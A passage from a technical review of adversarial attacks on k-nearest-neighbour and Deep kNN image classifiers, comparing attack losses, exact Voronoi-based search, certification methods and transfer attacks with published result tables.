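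Papernot and McDaniel used guide matching to test DkNN against an attacker who knows the defence. They matched only the first layer, and their guide was the image from another class with the closest first-layer features. This assumes that matching the first layer will make the later layers match too. Early layers are also harder to match than late ones. On Caffenet at 10/255, the attack of Sabour and colleagues left 12% of the original distance to the guide in the late layer but 66% in the second convolutional layer.

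Matching one guide is also stricter than necessary. Sitawarin and Wagner point out that the attacker only needs a large share of the neighbours to come from the wrong class, whichever images those are.

### A soft threshold for each vote

Sitawarin and Wagner's own loss approximates the vote directly. A reference gets a vote if its distance is below a threshold η, ideally the distance to the *k*-th neighbour. They replace this yes-or-no rule with a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1:

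minimise the sum of *w*ᵢ σ(‖*r*ᵢ − (*x* + δ)‖ − η), where σ(*u*) = 1/(1 + exp(−α*u*))

The sum covers *m* chosen references *r*ᵢ. The weight *w*ᵢ is +1 for references in the attacker's class and −1 for those in the true class, so lowering the sum brings the attacker's references inside the threshold and pushes the true class's references out. For DkNN, the formula uses feature vectors instead of pixels and sums the results over all layers.

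Computing η exactly would require a new neighbour search at every step, so Sitawarin and Wagner fix it at the average distance from a training image to its *k*-th neighbour. They also choose the references once, before the first step, and take all of them from the attacker's class. The −1 weights then have no effect. Like guide matching, the attack only moves the image towards references and doesn't push it away from any.

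The constant α sets the steepness of the sigmoid. They use 4 throughout and report making "minimal effort" to tune such settings. The effect of this value depends strongly on the scale of the distances. If distances are several units long, any reference more than about 4.2 units beyond the threshold contributes nothing in single precision, because σ rounds to exactly 1 and its slope becomes zero. If all feature vectors have length 1, no distance exceeds 2 and this cannot happen, but the threshold is very soft. With η = 0.5, a reference at distance 0.7 should get no vote but still gets 0.31 of one.

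### Raw pixels against features

Sitawarin and Wagner ran this attack on MNIST for up to 400 iterations, using *k* = 75 both for a vote on raw pixels and for DkNN. As a simple comparison, they also moved each image in a straight line towards the average image of another class. The mean l2 lengths cover only successful attacks:

| Classifier | Attack | Accuracy | Mean l2 length |
|---|---|---|---|
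| Pixel kNN | None | 95.74% | – |
| Pixel kNN | Towards a class average | 5.89% | 8.61 |
| Pixel kNN | Sigmoid, l2 | 9.89% | 6.57 |
| Pixel kNN | Sigmoid, l-infinity 0.2 | 85.14% | 5.28 |
| DkNN | None | 98.83% | – |
| DkNN | Towards a class average | 13.13% | 4.41 |
| DkNN | Guide image, l-infinity 0.2 | 88.91% | 2.66 |
| DkNN | Sigmoid, l2 | 0.00% | 2.16 |
| DkNN | Sigmoid, l-infinity 0.2 | 17.44% | 3.48 |

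At the same l-infinity budget of 0.2, guide matching hardly affected DkNN, while the sigmoid attack reduced its accuracy to 17.44%. DkNN therefore seems to have resisted guide matching more because that attack was weak than because DkNN is robust.

The same sigmoid attack left the pixel vote at 85.14%. Sitawarin and Wagner suggest that 0.2 may be too small a budget and that l-infinity is a poor norm for attacking a vote based on Euclidean pixel distance. Their explanation has some support, since moving all 784 pixels by 0.2 produces an l2 length of 5.6, less than the 6.57 their l2 attack needed on average.

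But the choice of norm cannot be the whole explanation, because the l2 attack also needed perturbations three times as long for pixels as for DkNN. A more basic difference is that an encoder can amplify small changes. In pixel space the Jacobian is the identity, so each pixel contributes only its own change to the distance. The best step for one pair of references is ε sign(*b* − *a*), and where both references are black, changing the pixel does not affect the difference between their distances from the input. An encoder with a large *J*ᵀ(*b* − *a*) can combine many small pixel changes, including changes to the background, into a large movement.

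The 85.14% probably also overestimates the pixel vote's robustness. In the exact calculation described earlier for 1-NN on MNIST pixels, an average l2 length of just 1.49 was enough. That was for one vote instead of 75, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the sigmoid attack missed many adversarial examples.

It isn't clear which distance the pixel vote used. The paper's explanation assumes Euclidean distance, but the accompanying slides by Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), *On the Robustness of Deep k-Nearest Neighbor*, give cosine distance for the same 95.74% classifier. With cosine distance, brightening every stroke by the same factor would not change the distances, and the sigmoid would be much softer than with Euclidean distance. DkNN used cosine distance, so the comparison between pixels and features may involve a change of distance measure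 as well as the change from one vote to a combination of four layers.

### AdvKNN: a network that imitates the vote

Li and colleagues avoid writing a formula for the neighbours at all. Their method, AdvKNN, trains a small network to predict the result of the vote from the features, and then runs FGSM or BIM on that network. Let *p* be the shares of the *k* votes that each class gets, *t* the winning class and *q* the small network's output. The training loss for one image is

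0.3 × (−log *q*ₜ) + the sum over classes of *p*(log *p* − log *q*)

The first term rewards predicting the winning class. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when *q* matches the vote shares exactly. If 60 of 75 neighbours are cats and 15 are dogs, the first term alone would push the cat output towards 1, and the second would push it to 0.80. Together they are smallest when the cat output is about 0.85, so the output still shows that dogs are a plausible alternative.

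The small network is a single fully connected layer, so it is essentially a second neural head on the same encoder. Its gradient is smooth and can be computed without a neighbour search, but the network can't reproduce the billion or so directions that a nearest-neighbour rule may use. It predicts about as accurately as the nearest-neighbour vote it imitates (98.75% against 98.98% on MNIST), but its gradients may still differ from those of the vote.

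Li and colleagues tested both FGSM and BIM with the original head's loss, with a network trained only on the winning labels, and with the full AdvKNN loss. The vote used *k* = 75, and "kNN" in the table means a vote at the last convolutional layer:

| Classifier | Dataset | Attack | Head's loss | Labels only | Labels and vote shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| kNN | MNIST | FGSM | 44.48% | 15.79% | 15.28% |
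| kNN | MNIST | BIM | 2.14% | 1.42% | 1.03% |
| kNN | SVHN | FGSM | 23.59% | 19.05% | 16.37% |
| kNN | SVHN | BIM | 15.26% | 12.87% | 9.28% |
| kNN | Fashion-MNIST | FGSM | 23.23% | 17.85% | 11.87% |
| kNN | Fashion-MNIST | BIM | 5.82% | 9.66% | 7.54% |
| DkNN | MNIST | FGSM | 54.90% | 28.57% | 28.08% |
| DkNN | MNIST | BIM | 16.80% | 6.49% | 5.97% |
| DkNN | SVHN | FGSM | 28.60% | 22.89% | 19.94% |
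| DkNN | SVHN | BIM | 17.90% | 13.98% | 10.23% |
| DkNN | Fashion-MNIST | FGSM | 31.65% | 30.38% | 24.65% |
| DkNN | Fashion-MNIST | BIM | 16.28% | 14.87% | 12.88% |

The new loss made the attack stronger in every case except BIM against the Fashion-MNIST kNN, where accuracy rose from 5.82% to 7.54%. Li and colleagues do not explain the exception. BIM's many steps may move the image so far that the imitation no longer resembles the vote, and further increases in its loss stop helping. The same perturbations did more damage to DkNN than those from the head's loss, so they weren't weaker against every classifier.

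On MNIST under FGSM, almost all of the improvement, from 44.48% to 15.79%, came from training on labels alone. This is puzzling because Li and colleagues warn that such training should produce nearly the same parameters as the original head. If it did, the improvement may come from replacing a very confident, saturated head with a fresh one rather than from aiming at the neighbours. Training another fresh layer on the true labels would separate these explanations, but they report no such test. The vote shares helped more noticeably on SVHN and Fashion-MNIST.

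The head-aimed DkNN baselines for MNIST and SVHN match the 2018 figures, so they were almost certainly not rerun. Li and colleagues' reimplementation of DkNN has a clean accuracy of 98.89% on MNIST and 90.35% on SVHN, compared with 99.1% and 90.9% for Papernot and McDaniel's original. Those DkNN rows therefore probably compare attacks on different trained networks, so the single-layer kNN rows are a better basis for comparing losses.

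Li and colleagues give the same attack settings as in 2018, including a budget of 0.25 on MNIST, but this is also in some doubt. They report an average l2 length of 1.49 for an attack that reduced DkNN's accuracy to 5.71% (their table has 5.97%). Changing only 36 pixels by 0.25 would give about this length, which is surprisingly short for a sign attack.

Aiming at the neighbours also makes DkNN's credibility score less useful for detecting attacks. Sitawarin and Wagner found that rejecting every image with a credibility below 0.1 would reduce clean MNIST accuracy to 91.15% and still let through 28% of their adversarial images at a budget of 0.2. Their images had an average credibility of 0.10. AdvKNN images reached 0.46 with slightly shorter perturbations, perhaps because the method approximates the neighbours' vote shares as well as the winning class.

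### The ASK loss

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *ASK*, returned to a formula based on distances. Their Adversarial Soft kNN (ASK) loss first finds the *K* nearest references in each class separately. It then gives each class *c* a score *s*_c, which is the average similarity between the image and those references divided by a temperature τ. The similarity is either the cosine or the negative Euclidean distance. The loss is the cross-entropy of these scores:

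−log[exp(*s*_y) / (exp(*s*₁) + exp(*s*₂) + …)], where *y* is the true class

Raising the loss moves the image away from its neighbours in the correct class and towards those in wrong classes, especially the closest wrong class. Averaging the similarities before taking the exponential gives all *K* references in a class equal weight, whereas the nearest one can dominate the soft minimum.

The temperature keeps the exponentials in a useful range. Wang and colleagues used τ = 0.03. The average difference in cosine similarity between the two leading classes was 0.05 when the attack succeeded and 0.16 when it failed. Dividing by 0.03 gives leads of about 1.7 and 5.2, well below the 17 at which saturation becomes a problem. With τ = 0.001 the leads would be 52 and 156. The attack still worked at temperatures up to 1,000 times higher than 0.03, but less well. This fits the formula, since a high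 temperature pulls the image almost equally towards all nine wrong classes.

The attack itself is PGD with 20 steps. The references stay fixed, so as with the sigmoid loss they can become outdated as the image moves. Wang and colleagues tested it on VGG16, a 16-layer network that they had adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 4/255. The attack budget was 8/255, with five neighbours and cosine similarity:

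| Layers that vote | ASK | AdvKNN | Sigmoid loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third convolutional block | 35.1% | 58.9% | 60.7% |
| Fourth convolutional block | 36.7% | 50.5% | 50.8% |
| Both | 41.0% | 54.1% | 54.9% |

ASK reduced accuracy by at least 13 percentage points more than either older loss. But all three attacks ran for 20 steps, and Sitawarin and Wagner originally ran their sigmoid-loss attack for 400, so the comparison may understate its strength. Running ASK for 100 steps reduced accuracy in the fourth block only slightly further, to 36.0%.

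The attack worked best when it targeted the nearest wrong-class references in the layer used for voting. In the third block, it left accuracy at 35.1%, compared with 46.4% when wrong-class references were chosen at random. Attacking the fourth block while the classifier took its vote from the third left accuracy at 49.0%. Both variants still lowered accuracy more than the older losses in the table.

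The distance measure mattered less. Using Euclidean distance instead of cosine similarity lowered accuracy under ASK by two to three points, to 32.2% in the third block and 34.5% in the fourth. A difference of this size seems unlikely to explain the 68-point contrast between pixels and DkNN in the 2019 results, although raw pixels may respond differently.

Most of the images that survived were surrounded by references from their own class. In 87% of failed attacks, all 50 nearest neighbours of the clean image had the true label, compared with 23% of successful attacks. This is what one would expect if a good encoder protects images by leaving no wrong-class references nearby.

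ASK also works on raw pixels, where no encoder amplifies the perturbation. With five neighbours, it reduced MNIST accuracy from 95.5% to 76.4% at a budget of 40/255 and to 70.5% at 60/255. At the smaller budget, about 0.16, ASK left lower accuracy than the sigmoid attack did at 0.2 (85.14%). The number of neighbours differs, but this is further evidence that the 2019 attack understated how vulnerable the pixel vote is. Most MNIST images were still classified correctly even at 60/255, a large l-infinity budget. Fashion-MNIST pixels were easier to attack, with accuracy falling from 82.3% to 49.3% and 41.2% at the same two budgets.

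### The wrong loss or too few steps

FGSM on a neural head has two disadvantages against a neighbour vote: it uses the wrong loss and takes only one step. The AdvKNN experiment can separate them, because it combines both losses with both attacks. For the vote at the last convolutional layer, these are the reductions in accuracy, in percentage points, from changing one thing at a time:

| Dataset | New loss, one step | New loss, many steps | More steps, head's loss | More steps, new loss |
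|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 29.2 | 1.1 | 42.3 | 14.3 |
| SVHN | 7.2 | 6.0 | 8.3 | 7.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 11.4 | −1.7 | 17.4 | 4.3 |

The effect of correcting the loss depends on whether the attacker already takes extra steps, and vice versa, so no single number gives each change's share of the improvement. On MNIST, correcting the loss lowers accuracy by a further 29.2 points for a one-step attack but only 1.1 points for BIM, which had already reduced accuracy to 2.14%. Averaged over the two possible orders of making the changes, the loss accounts for about 35% of the total improvement and the extra steps for 65%. The loss's share is about 46% on SVHN and 31% on Fashion-MNIST.

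The single step was the larger weakness on all three datasets, though only slightly on SVHN. The loss's share on MNIST may be overestimated if part of the improvement came from replacing a saturated head.

Sabour and colleagues also optimised the perturbation using a linear approximation of Caffenet at the original image. In the late layer, the resulting images stayed at least 80% of the original distance from the guide. Optimising with the real network reduced the distance to 12% of the original at a budget of 10/255, so most of the movement depended on gradients from points other than the starting image.

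The relative importance of loss and step count could be different for networks that resist head-aimed BIM better than these small ones. On the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, switching from AdvKNN to ASK reduced accuracy by a further 13 to 24 points with the number of steps held at 20, so a good neighbour-aimed loss can matter a lot even to an iterative attack. Wang and colleagues report neither a one-step version of ASK nor head-aimed PGD against the same votes, so we can't separate the effects of loss and step count in their results in the same way.

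## What iteration adds on a nearest-neighbour rule

Extra gradient steps can help against a neighbour vote for two reasons. The encoder is nonlinear, so its Jacobian *J* changes as the image moves, and so does the direction that closes the neighbour gap. The nearest references can also change, and when they do, a step aimed at the old ones no longer targets the references that decide the label.

A neural head has only the first problem, which comes from the encoder, because the head's weights are the same for every image. The leading wrong class can change during an attack, but with ten classes there are only nine candidates. A kNN vote on raw pixels has no encoder, so its only problem is that the references change. A kNN vote in feature space has both problems. Raw pixels are therefore useful for studying changing references on their own, and for 1-NN they also allow an exact answer to compare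 attacks with.

### When one step is exact

Without an encoder, the gap *D* for a fixed pair of references *a* and *b* is a linear function of the pixels, so the earlier formula for the best step is exact. The step ε sign(*b* − *a*) lowers *D* by 2ε‖*b* − *a*‖₁, and no other perturbation within the budget lowers it more. Clipping reduces this drop, but the clipped step is still the best because every pixel moves as far in its best direction as the budget and valid range allow. BIM would compute the same gradient at every step and end at the same image.

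A third reference can block this step. Take an image with two pixel values and measure everything in units of the budget, with the image at (0, 0). Put right-class references at *a* = (−3, −1) and *c* = (2, 3), and a wrong-class reference at *b* = (4, 0). The nearest right-class reference is *a*, so the step follows the signs of *b* − *a* and goes to (1, 1):

| Position of the image | Squared distance to *a* | To *c* | To *b* | *D* |
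|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start, (0, 0) | 10 | 13 | 16 | 6 |
| One full step, (1, 1) | 20 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| One half step, (0.5, 0.5) | 14.5 | 8.5 | 12.5 | 4 |
| Second half step, (1, 0) | 17 | 10 | 9 | −1 |

As predicted, the full step leaves the image much closer to *b* than to *a*. But it also brings the image close to *c*, and the label stays correct. A larger budget would not help, because along this diagonal the image approaches *c* faster than it approaches *b*.

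An attacker who takes half steps and searches for the neighbours again after the first step finds that *c* is now the nearest. The signs of *b* − *c* are (+1, −1), and the next half step changes the label. Recomputing the gradient without searching again would not have helped, because the gradient for *a* and *b* is the same everywhere. This matters for the sigmoid and ASK losses described earlier, which recompute the gradient at every step but keep their original references.

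For a fixed *b*, a careful descent cannot get stuck in a false minimum, even if the nearest right-class reference changes along the way. The gap between *b* and the nearest right-class reference is the largest of many linear functions, one for each right-class reference, so it is convex. Choosing *b* is harder because each wrong-class reference has its own convex function, but with 1-NN an attacker can try them all.

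### Searching the cells

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification*, turned this into an exact attack. Their region-based attack finds the closest point to the input in each wrong-class Voronoi cell (the region nearer to one reference than to any other) and keeps the closest of these.

Each flat wall of a cell is a linear inequality, so finding the closest point in the cell under the l2 norm is a quadratic program, which minimises a quadratic function subject to linear constraints. Under the l-infinity norm it is a linear program. In the two-pixel example, the l2 solution is the perturbation (0.46, −0.20), which moves the input to a point equally far from all three references. This perturbation has length 0.50, and no shorter one changes the label.

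The shape of a cell affects how far an image has to move to leave it. According to *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018), if the references densely sample a surface, their cells are elongated at right angles to it. A perturbation can therefore move an image far off the surface without taking it out of its cell.

When more than one neighbour votes, each cell contains the points that share the same set of *k* nearest references. With *n* references, there can be as many cells as there are ways to choose *k* of them, and each cell can have up to *k*(*n* − *k*) inequalities. For 2,000 references, there are 2,000 cells when *k* = 1, but up to 1.3 billion when *k* = 3 and about 270 trillion when *k* = 5. Many of these sets have no cell, but ruling them out also takes computation.

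Yang and colleagues therefore use an approximate version for larger *k*. It finds the cells that contain the 50 closest references with a wrong label and solves only the programs for those cells. The best result is a valid adversarial example if its cell has a wrong label, but a cell that the attack didn't examine may contain one with a smaller perturbation.

More recent theory suggests that the difficulty with larger *k* lies partly in the problem itself. Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors*, study how to explain a prediction by finding the closest input with a different label, which is the same calculation as a minimum-norm attack. For Euclidean distance, they give an algorithm whose running time is *n* raised to a power that grows in proportion to *k*. They also prove that the problem is W[1]-hard in *k*. This rules out an algorithm whose exponent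 stays fixed as *k* grows, assuming that the complexity classes FPT and W[1] differ, which nobody has proved.

The choice of distance also matters. Barceló and colleagues show that deciding whether an adversarial example exists within a given distance is NP-complete if the classifier and the attacker both measure distance by summing absolute pixel differences. With this distance, the surfaces halfway between references are no longer flat. Hard problems in this family can still be manageable in practice. Barceló and colleagues' solvers took under two minutes for 1-NN on data with hundreds of features and thousands of references. In one example, changing 13 of the 784 pixels in a black-and-white digit 4 makes 1-NN label it as a 9.

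### Searching outwards

The GeoAdEx algorithm in *Adversarial Examples for k-Nearest Neighbor Classifiers Based on Higher-Order Voronoi Diagrams* (2020) starts from the image's own cell and works outwards, instead of going through a list of cells. Crossing a wall between two neighbouring cells normally swaps one of the *k* nearest references for another, so the algorithm can list a cell's neighbours without constructing the whole diagram. It always visits the closest unvisited cell next and stops when it reaches one with a different label.

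The first such cell contains the closest adversarial example. A straight line from the image to that example crosses only cells that are at most as far away as the example, so the search reaches all of them before anything farther away. If the attacker stops the search early, the distance covered so far is a lower bound on the distance to the closest adversarial example, because every closer cell has the original label.

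This avoids wasting time on distant cells, but the number of cells near the image can still grow very quickly with *k*. For larger *k*, GeoAdEx approximates some of the steps and so loses the guarantee.

### Lower bounds without solving anything

Wang and colleagues (2019) solve almost the same quadratic programs for 1-NN, but pair each with its dual problem. The dual gives each right-class reference a multiplier of zero or more. Any choice of multipliers gives a lower bound on the length of the perturbation needed to reach a particular *b*, and the best choice gives the exact length. In the best choice, only the references that constrain the perturbation have positive multipliers.

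The simplest bound uses one right-class reference at a time. To get closer to *b* than to *a*, the image must cross the flat surface halfway between them, which is *D*/(2|*a* − *b*|) away. The largest of these distances over all right-class references is a lower bound for reaching *b*, and the smallest such bound over all wrong-class references applies to every attack. In the two-pixel example, the distances are 0.424 for *a* and 0.416 for *c*, so the bound is 0.42. The true minimum is higher, at 0.50, because the image must end up past both surfaces.

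On MNIST, this bound averaged 1.370, compared with an exact mean of 1.491. On Fashion-MNIST, it averaged 1.073, compared with 1.128. The calculation also works for larger *k* without taking longer, but the earlier results for 0s and 8s show that the gap between the guarantee and the best attack can then be wide.

The bounds also make the exact attack much faster. An MNIST image has about 54,000 wrong-class references, and each has its own quadratic program. Wang and colleagues sort these references by distance, keep the shortest successful perturbation found so far, and skip any reference whose lower bound exceeds that perturbation's length. On average, they had to solve only 2.53 programs per image. The exact attack took about three minutes for 100 images, compared with 2.7 minutes for a gradient attack on a smooth substitute for 1-NN.

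### Certifying a whole budget

Someone defending a classifier may only need to know whether any perturbation within a fixed budget changes the label. A certification method is sound if every input it certifies is safe from such perturbations, and complete if it certifies every safe input.

*Robustness verification of k-nearest neighbors by abstract interpretation* (Ranzato, 2024) describes a sound but approximate method that runs kNN on ranges of feature values instead of single values. It represents these ranges with intervals or with zonotopes, shapes that also record some of the dependence between features.

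The two-pixel example shows why distance ranges can be too cautious. If each pixel may change by up to 0.4, the squared distance to *a* can be anywhere from 7.1 to 13.5, and the squared distance to *b* from 13.0 to 19.5. These ranges overlap, and the range for *c* overlaps with that for *b* even more, so a simple interval calculation cannot show that the label is safe, although it is safe up to a change of 0.46 per pixel. The change that moves the image farthest from *a* is not the one that moves it closest to *b*, and any change within this limit that brings the image closer to *b* than to *a* leaves it closer still to *c*.

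Ranzato, Shakeel and Zanella (2025), in *Exact Robustness Certification of k-Nearest Neighbors*, present a sound and complete certification method for kNN. It divides the space into hypercubes and uses a graph to work out which references can be nearer than which others. They report that it certifies significantly more inputs than earlier methods and remains scalable. This is consistent with the hardness result, which concerns the worst case, since real data sets may be much easier.

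### Why a curved encoder breaks the exact methods

The cells in feature space are still flat-sided, and a quadratic program can still find the closest feature vector with a wrong label. But the attacker changes pixels, and there may be no valid image with those features. Even if one exists, the shortest move in feature space need not come from the smallest change to the image.

The inequalities are linear in the features but not in the pixels, so the set of successful images can be curved, split into separate pieces or contain holes. The problem for each *b* is no longer convex, and the dual bounds and cell distances no longer apply directly to pixels.

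An attacker could replace the encoder with its linear approximation, solve the quadratic program, move the image and repeat. This would be another iterative attack, and each solution would be exact only for the approximation. The lower bound still holds with an encoder only if it is divided by the encoder's Lipschitz constant, which usually makes it tiny when the encoder is deep.

### An attack that updates its references

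Sitawarin and Wagner (2020), in *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models*, kept the gradient approach of their 2019 attack, which also works through an encoder, and changed how it handles the references. For a vote on pixels, the new attack minimises

the sum over *m* guides of max(*w*ᵢ(‖*r*ᵢ − (*x* + δ)‖² − η²) + Δ, 0), plus *c*‖δ‖²

The guides *r*ᵢ are stored examples, and the threshold η is the distance from the image to its *k*-th nearest neighbour. The weight *w*ᵢ is +1 for a wrong-class guide and −1 for a right-class guide. A wrong-class guide adds to the loss only while it is outside the threshold, and a right-class guide only while it is inside. A small constant Δ, such as 0.00001, prevents exact ties.

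This is a hinge loss, so each guide's term falls linearly with the squared distance until it reaches zero, then stays there. It uses no exponentials, so distant references do not make it underflow. Once every guide is on the desired side of the threshold, only *c*‖δ‖² is left, and further steps shrink the perturbation. The attack tries several values of *c* to balance the guide terms against *c*‖δ‖².

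Half of the guides come from the right class, so the attack can push the image away from its own neighbours, which the 2019 version did not do. The attack also recomputes the guides and the threshold during the search, every 20 steps in the main test. With *k* = 1 and two guides, the loss starts with one reference from each class, which would be *a* and *b* in the two-pixel example. Without updates, the attack could stop at a point where *c* still keeps the label from changing, but an update replaces *a* with *c*.

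Finally, the attack runs from several starting points: the original image with a little random noise, and nearby stored examples that the classifier already gives a wrong label. From these stored examples, the attack only needs to move closer to the original while keeping the label wrong. This matters most with an encoder, where a descent from the original image can get stuck before the label changes.

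For DkNN, the attack sums the hinge losses from all layers, using a separate threshold for each layer. But to save computation, it chooses the guides using only the first layer. The nearest references in later layers may differ, so the updates only partly solve the problem of changing references.

### The test on 3s and 5s

Sitawarin and Wagner compared their attack with the region-based one on raw MNIST pixels, using 1,000 stored 3s and 1,000 stored 5s. The lengths are means over 200 test images, and the times are totals for 100 images:

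| *k* | Attack | Mean l2 length | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Region-based, exact | 2.475 | 30 hours |
| 1 | Region-based, 50 cells | 2.475 | 2 hours |
| 1 | Sigmoid loss, 2019 | 3.434 | 1 minute |
| 1 | Hinge loss, 2020 | 2.748 | 5 minutes |
| 3 | Region-based, 50 cells | 2.986 | 11 hours |
| 3 | Sigmoid loss, 2019 | 3.913 | 1 minute |
| 3 | Hinge loss, 2020 | 2.967 | 5 minutes |
| 5 | Region-based, 50 cells | 3.247 | 44 hours |
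| 5 | Sigmoid loss, 2019 | 3.976 | 1 minute |
| 5 | Hinge loss, 2020 | 3.091 | 5 minutes |

For *k* = 1, the 2019 attack's perturbations were 39% longer than necessary and the 2020 attack's were 11% longer. The improvement must come from the new loss, the better guides, the updates or the extra starting points, because there was no encoder whose curvature could explain it. Sitawarin and Wagner did not test these changes separately.

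The remaining 11% seems more likely to come from imperfect descent towards a reasonable target than from aiming at the wrong references. In Wang and colleagues' 2019 experiments on the full MNIST data, solving the quadratic program for only the nearest wrong-class reference gave a mean of 1.530, less than 3% above the minimum, and trying the ten nearest gave the minimum to three decimal places.

Exact search also need not take 30 hours. The region-based implementation solved its programs with little screening, whereas the method of Wang and colleagues took three minutes for 100 images with about 30 times as many references. The hardware and data differ, but there seems to be little reason to accept an approximate answer from a gradient attack for 1-NN on pixels.

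The 2020 attack has a clearer advantage for larger *k*. With *k* = 5, it found perturbations 5% shorter than the region-based attack, in 5 minutes instead of 44 hours. The region-based attack still examined only 50 cells, although there were far more possible cells, and each program had more constraints. Nobody knows how close either result is to the minimum, because the test included no exact solution for *k* = 3 or *k* = 5.

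### Cost, guarantees and failures

The methods differ in how much work they need and in what their results prove:

| Method | Work for one image | Guarantee | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM on the neural head | One forward and one backward pass | None | It follows the wrong rule, using a single gradient |
| One step aimed at *a* and *b* | A neighbour search, then one backward pass if there is an encoder | Largest fall in *D* for that pair, on pixels only | Another right-class reference becomes the nearest |
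| PGD on a surrogate with fixed references | One forward and one backward pass per step | None | The references become outdated, or the loss saturates |
| Hinge-loss attack, 2020 | Many steps from several starts, with repeated neighbour searches | None | The descent gets stuck or stops too far from the image |
| Exact search for 1-NN | A few quadratic programs after screening | Smallest perturbation | It cannot handle a curved encoder |
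| One-pair lower bound | Distances between references and to the image | No shorter perturbation works | It is too cautious |

Exact search avoids both the overestimates of robustness that come from failed attacks and the underestimates that come from weak lower bounds. At an l-infinity budget of 0.1 on MNIST, Wang and colleagues found that attack and verification both put a 1-NN classifier's error rate at 27.06%. For an ordinary neural network, the attack gave 81.68% and the verifier could not guarantee any correct predictions, so the true rate was between 81.68% and 100%.

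Exact solutions also show that PGD on a surrogate can miss much smaller adversarial perturbations. Yang and colleagues ran PGD on a soft nearest-neighbour model for nine two-class data sets, with the image data reduced to 25 features. The mean l-infinity perturbation was 1.5 to 6.4 times the minimum. On eight of the data sets, simply moving towards the centre of nearby wrong-class examples worked better.

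The substitute attack tested by Wang and colleagues came much closer to the minimum, with l2 perturbations 8% longer on MNIST and 12% longer on Fashion-MNIST. The norm may explain part of the difference. Sitawarin and Wagner limited their 2020 attack to l2 because gradient methods generally do badly at finding the smallest l-infinity perturbation. Tuning probably matters too, and in feature space there is no exact solver that would show when an attack is badly tuned.

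## Perturbations carried over from another model

All the attacks described so far use the target's encoder, its reference set or both. An attacker who has neither can still try a transfer attack by running FGSM or PGD on a separately trained neural network and submitting the perturbed images to the kNN classifier.

Whether this works depends on the length of the perturbation and on its direction. To a first approximation, a perturbation δ lowers the neighbour gap *D* by

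2*v*·δ = 2‖*v*‖₂‖δ‖₂ cos θ

As before, *v* is the direction in pixel space that closes the gap fastest, and θ is the angle between *v* and δ. The attacker doesn't know *v* and has to hope that the two models respond to similar patterns.

### The transfer matrix of 2016

Papernot and colleagues tested how perturbations carry over between five kinds of classifier on MNIST: a convolutional network, logistic regression, a support vector machine (SVM), a decision tree and 1-NN on raw pixels. An SVM separates classes with the surface that leaves the widest margin, and a decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to single pixels. They computed perturbations on each model and tried them on all five, and on an ensemble that combined the five models' votes. For the network, logistic regression and 1-NN, they used FGSM with a budget of 0.25, and they used the soft minimum to obtain a gradient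 for 1-NN.

The network and 1-NN both resisted images from the other models well. The network misclassified between 0.82% and 38.27% of the images, depending on the source. The decision tree was the easiest target, misclassifying at least 47.20% of the images from every source, including 1-NN.

The network's range includes its results on images computed from the network itself, so FGSM fooled even its source model at most 38.27% of the time. Images that usually fail to fool their source model are a weak test of any other model, so 1-NN's resistance to them is little evidence that it would resist stronger attacks.

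Papernot and colleagues also tried perturbations on other models of the same kind, each trained on a different set of 10,000 digits. Logistic regression misclassified more than 94% of the perturbed images, and neural networks at least 49%. Decision trees and 1-NN did better. Papernot and colleagues suggest this could be because neither model is differentiable, but decision trees were the most vulnerable targets when the perturbation came from a different kind of model, so a lack of gradients offers no general protection. A more direct explanation for 1-NN is that a second classifier stores different digits, so its nearest references are different, and so is the direction that closes its gap.

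An attacker without training data can build the substitute network by querying the target for labels. Papernot and colleagues started with 100 digits, trained a network on the target's labels, added copies of the digits shifted along the network's gradient signs, and repeated the process. After nine rounds, the substitute agreed with 1-NN on 81.8% of test digits. A version that needed 3,600 labels instead of 102,400 reached 82.5%. However, agreement on clean digits does not guarantee that the two models are vulnerable to perturbations in similar directions, and the commercial classifiers they later fooled were not known to use nearest neighbours; Amazon's was a logistic regression.

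*A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) points out that this work showed transfer between neural networks and older kinds of model only on toy data.

### Features computed from wearable sensors

Sah and Ghasemzadeh (2020), in *Adversarial Transferability in Wearable Sensor Systems*, ran a similar test on three accelerometer datasets. The task was to recognise activities such as walking and sitting from 45 hand-designed statistics. They computed perturbations on a small neural network and tried them on a kNN classifier that used the same statistics. The perturbation budget was 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1, a quarter of the full range.

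The momentum attack in the table is BIM with a running total of earlier gradients, which keeps the steps from changing direction so often. The figures are the percentages of perturbed samples that fooled each classifier:

| Data | Classifier | FGSM | BIM | Momentum | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCI | Source network | 94.8% | 99.8% | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| UCI | kNN | 81.4% | 86.3% | 87.6% | 7.1% |
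| MHEALTH | Source network | 87.1% | 97.0% | 95.9% | 100.0% |
| MHEALTH | kNN | 73.6% | 79.7% | 81.5% | 3.7% |
| Daily Log | Source network | 78.1% | 89.4% | 88.3% | 100.0% |
| Daily Log | kNN | 56.9% | 51.7% | 57.9% | 4.3% |

BIM harmed kNN more than FGSM did on two data sets and less on the third. The Carlini-Wagner attack caused the source model to misclassify almost every time but hardly affected kNN, as expected from its small perturbations. Perturbations aimed at a particular wrong label also transferred poorly. BIM made kNN classify 28%, 26% and 4% of samples as "sitting".

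The budget was so large that some of these numbers are hard to interpret. UCI has six activities, so random guessing would be wrong 83% of the time, about as often as kNN was under FGSM and BIM. The attacks also changed the statistics directly, but a real attacker would have to find sensor readings that produce the changed values.

Perturbations computed on nearest-neighbour models also transferred well. Sah and Ghasemzadeh ran FGSM on a soft version of kNN with the UCI data, and the perturbations fooled the neural network on 77.4% of samples and the other classifiers on 85% to 90%. They conclude that perturbations computed on non-parametric models transfer less well, which fits their results for decision trees but not their results for kNN.

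### From VGG16 to histograms of edges

In *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms*, Hsain, Abdelkader and colleagues report the most detailed test on photographs. They generated perturbations on VGG16, trained on CIFAR-10, and applied them to classifiers that used histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), a hand-designed summary of the edges in an image.

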